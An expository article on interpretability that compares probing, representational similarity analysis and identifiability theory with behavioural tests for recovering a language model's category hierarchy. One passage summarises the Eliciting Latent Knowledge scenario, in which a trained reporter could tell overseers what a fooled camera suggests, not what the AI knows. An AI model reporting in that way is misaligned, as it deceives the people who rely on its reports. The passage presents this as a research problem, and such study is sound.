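# Recovering a Language Model's Implicit Ontology from Its Internal Geometry, Compared with Behavioural Tests of Knowledge

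## Implicit ontologies, hidden states and the tests of knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To do this, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, each of which fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The distances and angles between these points make up the model's internal geometry, in which words with related meanings tend to lie close together. Some researchers interpret this geometry as the model's own scheme of categories. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of such networks, calls this scheme an "ontology" and argues that nobody can fully understand a model's computation without it. Behavioural tests, the older method, put questions to the model and mark its replies, and their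 results do not always agree with what researchers find in the geometry.

A model's implicit ontology is the set of categories, category memberships and relations between categories that its processing distinguishes, whether or not the model can state them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) includes a small example. Organism is at the top of the hierarchy, with plant and animal below it, flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. Every link in this hierarchy is hypernymy, the "is a kind of" relation. A bird is a kind of animal, so "animal" is a hypernym of "bird".

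A model with this tree might answer yes when asked whether a bird is an animal. It might also carry properties down the branches. If told that all animals have some unfamiliar enzyme, it would infer that birds and fish have it but not that flowers do. Psychologists call this property inheritance. It doesn't prove that the model has the category "animal", because the model could give the same answers by extending the property to whatever resembles the thing it was told about. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tested four models and found that their judgements tracked both the taxonomy and the similarity of the two nouns. Similarity also explained many of their mistakes.

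### Ontologies, facts and WordNet

An ontology differs from a stock of facts. The statement that Lionel Messi plays for Argentina is a fact about an individual. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses "ontological" for knowledge such as that Messi is a person, that persons are a kind of animal, and that only a person can be a member of a sports team. A model can have these categories without knowing which team Messi plays for. It may also complete "an owl is a" with "bird" because that string was common in its training text, yet not group owls with other birds anywhere else.

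A quiz on individual facts therefore cannot replace a test of categories. LAMA, an early and influential set of queries, tests models on relational facts from existing databases. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) instead tests whether models can tell, given a pair of concepts, if one falls under the other. Wu and colleagues used invented words. They told the model that a meaningless X is a person and that a person is an animal, and had it fill in what X therefore is, so memorised sentences about X could not help. When they asked directly for the superclass of a given class, their best model ranked a correct answer first 37.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for guessing by frequency. The models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 and 2019, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, but the test design is not outdated.

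Such tests are usually marked against WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses linked by hypernymy and other relations. A sense in WordNet can have several parents, so Nava and Wyart had to choose one parent for each word to get a tree, and they kept only words with a single sense among their candidates. A concept such as "bird" can be defined by its members (owl, robin) or by the attributes they share (feathers, eggs), but WordNet lists only the members. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) therefore used another language model, GPT-4o, to write attributes and mark which concepts had them. WordNet is also only one human classification, so a model that doesn't match it may still have categories of its own.

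### From text to hidden states

The model first splits a text into tokens and assigns each a starting vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP part, a small network, then processes each position separately, taking as input h′_ℓ, the vector after attention's output is added. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, so contributions accumulate across layers. A hidden state is the model's vector for one token position after a given layer.

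"The model's vector for bird" is a loose phrase, because the word has a different hidden state after every layer and in every sentence. Any single vector for "bird" therefore depends on how researchers select or combine these states. The eight models studied in *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) had 28 to 42 layers, and each hidden state held between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers. In one version of their experiment, Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's hidden states over 50 natural sentences. In another, they used its hidden state in a fixed question about its meaning.

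At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden state into a prediction. Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u_y, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state h: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | text) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ exp(h · u_z), with the sum running over every token z in the vocabulary.

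A toy model has two dimensions and two tokens, "bird" and "fish", with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the hidden state h is (2, 1), the scores are 2 for "bird" and 1 for "fish", and "bird" gets a probability of about 73%.

Cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures only direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle, as "bird" and "fish" are in the toy model. These distances and angles, together with the subspaces described below, make up a model's internal geometry. But the angles depend on the coordinates. If "bird" stays at (1, 0) while "fish" moves to (1, 1) and the hidden state to (2, −1), the scores are still 2 and 1, but the right angle becomes 45 degrees. Xiong states the general rule that applying any invertible matrix A to the unembedding vectors and its inverse transpose to the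 hidden states leaves every output probability unchanged. Interpreting angles therefore requires a rule for fixing the coordinates. A common choice is whitening, a linear rescaling that gives a set of vectors equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions.

A subspace is a flat slice of a space, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Much of this research assumes that a category takes up only a few of the thousands of dimensions available. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of recovering concepts, treats the task as locating a low-dimensional structure, which may be flat or curved. The softmax formula involves only the final hidden state, so theorems that start from it establish nothing about earlier layers, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

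### What each kind of test records

A behavioural test uses only what the model outputs, and such tests differ in how much of the output they keep. The simplest use only the text and need no access to the model's scores. If the model answers "Is a bird an animal?" freely, someone has to mark the answer. Forced choice limits the replies. Schiekiera and colleagues gave the model a cue word with 16 candidates and had it pick the two most related in meaning, repeating this 313 times per cue so that each of the other 4,999 words in their vocabulary came up once. In free association, the model was given only the cue and produced five words, over 126 runs. One reply carries little information, but counting the replies in a table with one row per cue gives a map of meaning, in which cues with similar rows count as close.

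Other behavioural tests record token probabilities as well, which lets the tester see the logit margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for two answer tokens such as YES and NO. A model can answer YES whether the margin is 0.2 or 8, and a tester who sees only the text would have to sample many times to tell the difference. Wu and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test is in this group because they ranked the candidate answers by log probability.

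Internal tests start from hidden states. The simplest builds a similarity matrix from the cosine between the hidden states of every pair of words. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such matrices by correlating their pairwise similarities over the same items. The underlying spaces need not have the same number of dimensions, or even be of the same kind, so RSA can compare a matrix built from hidden states with one built from forced choices.

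A probe is a small classifier or linear map that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe for "animal" learns a constant and a weight for each dimension of the hidden state, and its score is the weighted sum plus the constant. Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (an animal word) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Probes are also one way to get a concept vector, which is a vector estimated to stand for membership in a category. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines such a vector for "animal". Researchers can also use probes to look for hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that a score computed from hidden states captures better than any score computed from outputs. *Inside-Out*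 (2025) reports hidden knowledge in every model it examined.

A probe with thousands of dimensions to work with can memorise which word has which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. A control baseline repeats the measurement on shuffled, random or text-only material to show what score arises without the claimed structure. For a probe, this means assigning each word a random label, training again and subtracting the new score from the original. An accuracy of 95% is impressive if random labels give 55%, but means very little if they give 93%.

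Probes need labels, so they can only find categories that someone thought to look for. Unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders, try to do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. People, or another model, then inspect what activates each direction and name it. These names can be misleading. For example, Goodfire found a curve in one model's hidden states along which words were ordered by how well they rhymed with "-ore". The autoencoder had split that curve into pieces with names like "words beginning with 'Hor'", and a reader could not have told from those names that the curve represented rhyme.

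The remaining method is intervention, which means changing a hidden state during processing and measuring the effect on the output. Goodfire's example is a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. Its internal vectors for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers pushed a vector along that curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill, but pushing it in a straight line between two positions garbled the picture.

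### Three claims about a recovered ontology

A claim to have recovered a model's ontology can mean that the categories are decodable from the hidden states, that similarities among the hidden states follow the categories, or that the model's computation uses the categories. Authors easily move from one claim to another, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

The top split of the organism tree is decodable if a probe separates "bird" and "fish" from "flower" and "tree", does the same for words it never trained on, and clearly beats its control baseline. The result depends heavily on which category the investigator tries, so a failed probe may mean only that the category was wrong. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy,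 while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Had the researchers tested only the colours, they would have concluded that the model had no simple code for the board.

A probe can decode a category from a model's vectors even if the category doesn't organise the space. Suppose word vectors have two coordinates. The first runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how common the word is, and the second is +0.1 for animals and −0.1 for plants. A probe on the second coordinate separates animals from plants perfectly, yet the nearest neighbour of "bird" may well be "tree", because the two words are about equally common. Showing that a taxonomy organises the space requires evidence that words close together in the taxonomy tend to have vectors close together, and that a shuffled taxonomy fits much worse. RSA and similarity matrices can provide this evidence because they compare distances between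 words, which probe accuracy doesn't measure.

The strongest claim, and the hardest to support, is that the model uses the tree. Nava and Wyart found a similar tree-like arrangement in word vectors computed only from counts of which words occur near each other. A table of such vectors performs no further computation, so the arrangement can exist without being used. Testing for use in a language model requires intervention. If the model uses the tree, moving a hidden state from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal the output is about, but not the probability that it is about an animal. The results of such interventions often differ from probe results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the object positions, but swapping in vectors from another image there no longer changed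 the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps did change the answer, even though probes recovered little. In language models, researchers have removed the direction a probe found and measured how much performance fell. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that work showed that a property's probe score need not correspond to its importance for the task.

Barez and colleagues explain why the results of removal experiments are hard to interpret. A model that still performs well after the removal may have been using the information all along, because it kept a second copy elsewhere or reached the answer another way. If performance collapses, the removal may have taken out other information too. So a drop after removing the "animal" direction is evidence that the model uses it only if removing an unrelated direction does less harm.

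## What a model's answers leave undetermined about its internals

Researchers who look inside a model assume that its answers don't fully determine how it sorts the world. W. V. Quine examined this assumption for human speakers in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the translation, because the linguist would first have to translate the word for "same", and she could adjust that translation to make any of the readings fit the replies.

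A model can pass a short quiz about animals without having the category "animal", by judging how closely each item resembles a dog or a bird. A longer quiz that included corals and sponges would reveal the difference, because the model would misclassify them. But no quiz could settle whether, in Quine's example, a speaker's word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Quine held that there was no fact about which translation was right, even in the speaker's head.

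Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It would pass any test of its replies, yet Block denied that it was intelligent, since all the intelligence came from the programmers. It also has no implicit ontology, because nothing in it treats owls and robins alike. No real model works entirely like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so even a model with a trillion parameters must handle nearly all of them with machinery that many texts share. But we can't tell from this count which categories, if any, the shared machinery uses.

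Goodfire is optimistic about what studying a model's internals can reveal. It argues that programs work on data structures, so someone trying to find out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are would make some progress and then get stuck. In its view, a neural network's data structures are geometric arrangements that come from the training data. For example, January appears in contexts like those of December and February, and unlike those of June, so a model that captures these regularities efficiently arranges the months in a ring. Goodfire expects that fully understanding both representation and computation would let people know exactly when a model will fail. Most of its examples, such as the calendar and the colour wheel, are structures people already knew, which makes them easy to recognise.

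The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) considers the harder case of a model whose categories differ from ours. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might fool the camera, so people want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They train a component to answer such questions, using situations they can check themselves. Two different mechanisms would do equally well in this training. One reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the camera, and then people can't check which answer is right. Access to the internals may not be enough, because the AI may predict the video without any internal variable that corresponds to "the diamond". Someone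 would then have to translate between the AI's categories and ours, which brings back Quine's problem.

### Total information and usable information

Hidden states carry at least as much information as answers in every model, so this alone is a poor reason to look inside one. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, computing on X cannot increase this quantity: for any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A model computes its answer from its hidden states, so they must carry at least as much information as the answer about whether an owl is a bird. But the model computes its hidden states from the text, so the words "Is an owl a bird?" carry at least as much information as any hidden state. In fact, the words carry all the information there is about the correct answer, because the wording of the question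 settles it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle about intercepted messages in cipher. In principle, the messages hold as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. To anyone with ordinary means they are worthless. So Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. A predictor's loss on one case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it has X to go on, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach with nothing to go on. Usable information is the difference:

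I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Mutual information and usable information can differ. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the word is an animal exactly when a and b are equal. Together the coordinates determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a linear probe can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to "animal" every time. For linear probes, the usable information is zero. If a later layer computes the product ab and stores it as a third coordinate, the probe only has to read its sign, and the usable information rises to one bit. The later layer has made existing information easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a step like this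 creates no new information, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

The claim that a model's internals hold more than its answers is therefore meaningful only relative to some family of predictors V. If V is large enough to include the model's own computation, the text alone does just as well as the hidden states. The comparison can also be unfair if researchers fit a probe on a thousand labelled examples and compare it with the model's bare yes or no, because only the probe has been trained on those examples. A fairer test would also fit a predictor to the output probabilities, and measured gaps between probes and answers are hard to interpret without one. Flexible predictors bring a further difficulty, because the bound that Xu and colleagues prove on the error of an estimate from a finite sample grows with the flexibility of V. The bound typically shrinks with the square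 root of the number of examples.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that I_V(X → Y) and I_V(Y → X) can differ. For example, a hidden state may predict a category perfectly even though the category predicts very little of the hidden state.

### Whether distances can fix meaning

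A probe can extract a category from many different arrangements of points, but the claim that a model has a taxonomy is about the arrangement itself. In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, in which a concept is a point or region in the space of a network's possible activations and gets its meaning from its position relative to other concepts. On this view, two people share a concept if it has the same relative position in both of their spaces.

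Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that two states can occupy "the same position" only if their spaces have the same dimensions. If one axis of your space measures brightness and the matching axis of mine measures size, equal coordinates don't show that our states have the same content. Churchland would need an account of when two states have the same content to establish that both axes measure brightness, but his theory was supposed to supply that account. The problem is worse for brains or networks with different numbers of units, which have no common axes.

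Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 by training small networks to classify colours, varying how the colours were encoded and the number of hidden units. Within each network they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of colours, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were high even between networks with different encodings and different numbers of hidden units. This method is essentially RSA, before it had that name, and it doesn't require matching one network's axes to another's.

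This answers the objection about dimensions, but distances alone still don't determine what the points stand for. In the organism tree, plant and animal each have two kinds below them. If a model's vectors fitted that tree perfectly, with equal distances on both sides, swapping the plant and animal branches would leave every distance unchanged, so the distances alone would not show which branch was the animals. Laakso and Cottrell knew which point was which because they had presented the colours themselves. In a language model, the words attached to the vectors show what each vector stands for. Laakso and Cottrell's method also assumes that the distances within one network mean something.

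### How far the output probabilities fix the geometry

In the last layer of a language model, there is a specific reason to doubt that they do. As the toy model of "bird" and "fish" showed, the angles there can change while every score stays the same. This happens because an invertible matrix A, applied to the hidden states, cancels against its inverse transpose, A^(−T), applied to the unembedding vectors:

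(A h) · (A^(−T) u) = hᵀ Aᵀ A^(−T) u = h · u

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three words, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "car". The cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0.8. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every hidden state by 3, a hidden state of (2, 1.5) becomes (2, 0.5).

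| Word | Vector before | Vector after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.8) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| car | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cosine between "dog" and "cat" has fallen to 0.8/√3.88, or 0.41, while the cosine between "cat" and "car" has risen from 0.60 to 0.91. The nearest neighbour of "cat" has therefore changed from "dog" to "car", although both versions of the model give the same answers to every prompt.

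In a space of 3,072 dimensions, an invertible matrix can turn any set of up to 3,072 linearly independent word vectors into any other such set of the same size, including one in which all the vectors are at right angles. A study of a few hundred plant and animal words could therefore find a neat taxonomy in one model and none in another, even if the two models have identical outputs. Whitening removes this ambiguity by choosing one inner product, but we can't tell from the outputs whether it is the right one.

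Some properties stay the same under every such change. A flat boundary between animals and plants stays flat, so a linear probe with weights w has an exact counterpart with weights A^(−T)w, and "animal" is as decodable as before. Parallel lines also stay parallel. But distances, angles and nearest neighbours can change, and RSA depends on these.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, the hidden states of two models that give identical probabilities for every text can differ only by an invertible linear map. Suppose the models have hidden states h and h′, each with M dimensions. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. In each model, that logarithm equals the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, dotted with the hidden state, because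 the sum in the softmax formula cancels. Take M pairs of tokens and collect these differences as the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. This gives M equations, Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. If both matrices are invertible, which is the condition the proof needs, h′ equals h multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every text.

The diversity condition is that L and L′ are invertible. This requires at least M + 1 tokens whose unembedding vectors point in enough different directions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the condition easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and hidden states with thousands of dimensions.

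Someone who knows the unembedding vectors can solve the same equations for h. In the toy model, the log ratio of "cat" to "dog" is 0.5 and that of "car" to "dog" is −0.5. The only hidden state that fits these ratios is (2, 1.5) with the original vectors and (2, 0.5) with the stretched ones. So if the diversity condition holds, the final hidden state contains no information that is missing from the complete list of token probabilities. A probe on that layer can still outperform a behavioural test, but only because the layer's information is more usable or because the tester discarded most of the probabilities.

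The theorem only relates two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this differs from relating a learned representation to the true factors behind the data. Two models could therefore have perfectly matching ontologies that fit the world badly.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Models with identical probabilities then correspond linearly only in the subspaces that contribute to the scores, and outside these the hidden states can differ arbitrarily. Researchers have found that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Another model with the same outputs may lack this property, because identical outputs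 guarantee it only within the contributing subspace. Within that subspace, the differences are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a constant multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. A tester with token probabilities could look for that pattern without examining the model's internals. Other properties, including a form of linear probing, hold in all of the equivalent models or in none, provided they depend only on the parts of the vectors that affect the scores.

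All of this assumes that the probabilities match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can have nearly identical probabilities but very different hidden states. They construct a pair of models in which the vectors for the labels are shuffled around the space, then lengthen all the unembedding vectors without changing the hidden states. Both models become confident in the same top label, so the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, which is zero for identical distributions, approaches zero. When the length of the unembedding vectors increased from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of hidden states, which is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other, never exceeded 0.001.

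The construction works because this divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely labels, while the geometry depends on them. An image classifier may give nearly all its probability to "cat" or "dog", so its outputs hardly depend on where it places "spaceship" and "chair". Next-token prediction is often similar, since only a few continuations of a text are plausible. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions, based on the variance of log probabilities, that counts the unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 3,072 dimensions, the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.00016.

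They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached nearly equal losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This pair shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equal geometry, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the divergence between the two output distributions was about 1.1, which is not small. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, so representations in large models may differ less than the worst case allows. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that representations are nearly identifiable in off-the-shelf pretrained models, and that independent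 component analysis, which finds axes along which the data vary independently, can resolve the remaining linear freedom. The choice of axes then depends on a statistical assumption about the representations.

Nielsen and colleagues call extending these theorems to intermediate layers an open problem, and researchers who interpret those layers must choose how to read them. Several methods, known as lenses, translate a hidden state from a middle layer into vocabulary tokens. In *Is there even a ground-truth for LLMs' internal representations?*, chunweima compares three lenses on the prompt "The capital of France is" and finds that they give markedly different paths through the layers. chunweima developed one of the three and promotes it in the post, but concedes that confirming any lens as the true one would require already knowing the truth.

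### The same function with different similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a very simple network that multiplies the input x by one matrix to get a hidden vector h = W₁x, then multiplies h by another to get the output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes the hidden vectors without changing the output. They derived equations for every pair of matrices that achieves the lowest possible error on a given task, including pairs that no such Q would reach.

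In one task used by Braun and colleagues, a network receives each item as a random vector and must mark which nodes of a small taxonomy the item falls under. One perfect solution has hidden vectors that form the outline of an elephant when plotted as points. Their similarity matrix has a lot of structure, but none of it reflects the taxonomy. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) of this network would miss the taxonomy, even though the network reproduces it without error. When Braun and colleagues varied the weights at random while keeping the solutions perfect, the RSA correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, even if both computed the same function throughout.

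If the network also keeps the hidden vectors and the readout weights as small as possible, only one similarity matrix remains, in which items closer together in the hierarchy are more similar. Minimising the size of the two weight matrices instead also gives a unique similarity matrix, but one that mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights can push a network towards the first kind of solution, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. They showed that the expected error under weight noise grows with the size of the hidden vectors and the readout weights, so only the solutions that minimise both are optimal.

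Braun and colleagues then tried a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used an optimiser to reshape its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same, though not necessarily the probabilities. Stricter manipulations preserve the output exactly. For example, adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights changes the distances between hidden states without affecting the output. With exact manipulations of this sort, Braun and colleagues could also give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to its task.

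Nobody has found an elephant in the similarity matrix of a network that had only ordinary training. Before the reshaping, the digit network's similarity matrix followed the digit classes, as expected after training from small initial weights. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a language model's geometry to be arbitrary, but it does undermine inferring a shared geometry from a shared function, or a shared function from a shared geometry. When a taxonomy appears in a model's similarities, it may be partly because training favours small weights, and not only because the task requires it.

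### Equal accuracy with unequal variance

The mismatch in the elephant example was deliberately engineered, but ordinary training produces a milder one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks made no errors on either feature, even on held-out data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%.

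These figures come from predicting the hidden states from the feature. A linear readout can decode both features perfectly from the hidden states, since the network's last layer does this already. The two features are therefore equally available to a linear probe, but they account for very unequal shares of the geometry. Plotting the hidden states along the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature, so someone looking at the plot would conclude that the network computes only one simple feature.

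The gap arises partly because the networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap also arises because a network can build a hard feature from intermediate steps in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant digits, the gap disappeared.

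They also checked that the network used the representations they had measured. Adding or subtracting one feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift, so a direction with little variance can strongly affect the output.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives misleading results on networks that compute both an easy and a hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that, by RSA, these networks looked almost the same as networks that compute only the easy feature, and very different from networks that compute only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

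The pattern extends to transformers, the type of network that language models use. Near the output, simpler features and features reported earlier in the sequence generally had more variance. On sentences from an artificial grammar of English, Lampinen and colleagues found that the identity of the noun in a given role had far more variance than its number (singular or plural). They suggest that features with more possible values take up more variance near the output. A category such as "animal" is also a two-way distinction over many nouns, so a model could use it reliably even if it had little variance, though these experiments didn't test taxonomic categories. The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In some image networks, shape dominated colour even though it was the harder feature. With one common optimiser, moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) also gave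 the hard features a slight advantage by the end.

Lampinen and colleagues also give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data and keeps every intermediate result encrypted. A system built this way could use a taxonomy at every step without leaving a readable trace in its internal states. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks end up with more readable formats.

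Lampinen and colleagues found a similar bias when they switched to cosine similarity. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven tools, so they may never test the features those tools miss. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible. In their small networks, listing what the network could do would have revealed the hard feature at once, and they could then have searched the hidden states for it.

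## Reading a category hierarchy from word vectors

Park and colleagues look for a taxonomy in a language model's final layer, where softmax ties the geometry directly to the output. Their method turns a list of words, such as every animal word in the vocabulary, into a concept vector. Their theory predicts the angles between a category's vector and the vectors for its subcategories. They tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. All the measurements use unembedding vectors, which don't change after training, so anyone with the model's weights can repeat the measurements without running the model on text.

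### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for calculating lengths and angles from coordinates, and the dot product is the most familiar one. A change of coordinates can alter the angles in the last layer without altering any output probability, so Park and colleagues needed a reason to prefer one inner product over the others. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary freely while the other stays the same. For example, a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are causally separable, because "king" can change to "queen" (sex only), "roi" (language only) or "reine" (both). A causal inner product is one that makes the directions for causally separable concepts orthogonal (at right angles).

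Nobody could list every pair of separable concepts, so Park and colleagues approximate the causal inner product by whitening the vocabulary. Let ū be the average unembedding vector over all tokens, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The whitened vector for token y is then

g_y = Σ^(−1/2) (u_y − ū)

The hidden states get the inverse transformation. Subtracting ū shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The dot product of two whitened vectors is (u_y − ū)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u_z − ū). A change of coordinates cancels out of this expression, so whitening removes the ambiguity in the angles.

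Whitening only removes correlations across the vocabulary. This is a good substitute for causal separability if separable concepts also vary independently across tokens when every token is weighted equally, regardless of its frequency. The choice of inner product is therefore part of the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the idea of concepts as directions covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

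### From a word list to a concept vector

Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" by the effect of adding it to a hidden state. The next word should become more likely to be about an animal, while other concepts stay the same. These include causally separable concepts, such as the language of the output, and subordinate ones, such as whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. A vector that also made mammals more likely relative to birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

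The choice between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "animal", so this requirement means that adding the animal vector v must leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Adding v changes the logarithm of that ratio by v · (g_dog − g_cat), so this dot product must be zero. By the same reasoning, all animal words have the same dot product with v, and all other words share a different one. A suitable choice of origin sets the value for the other words to 0 and leaves the animal words at a positive constant. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate equality, with the spread within each group small compared with the gap between the groups. The constant also determines the vector's length, which they need to subtract one concept from another.

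To estimate v, they use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. Let m be the average of the whitened vectors for the category's words, and C the covariance matrix of those vectors. The estimate is

d = C⁺m / |C⁺m|  and  v = (d · m) d

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Multiplying m by C⁺ turns it away from the directions in which the category's words differ among themselves, so their dot products with d come out nearly equal. A word's projection onto the concept is g_y · v / |v|², which should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. Most categories have too few words for a reliable covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the noisy matrix towards a simpler one. They also tried the plain average m as the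 concept vector. It was similar to v, but the projections were more scattered.

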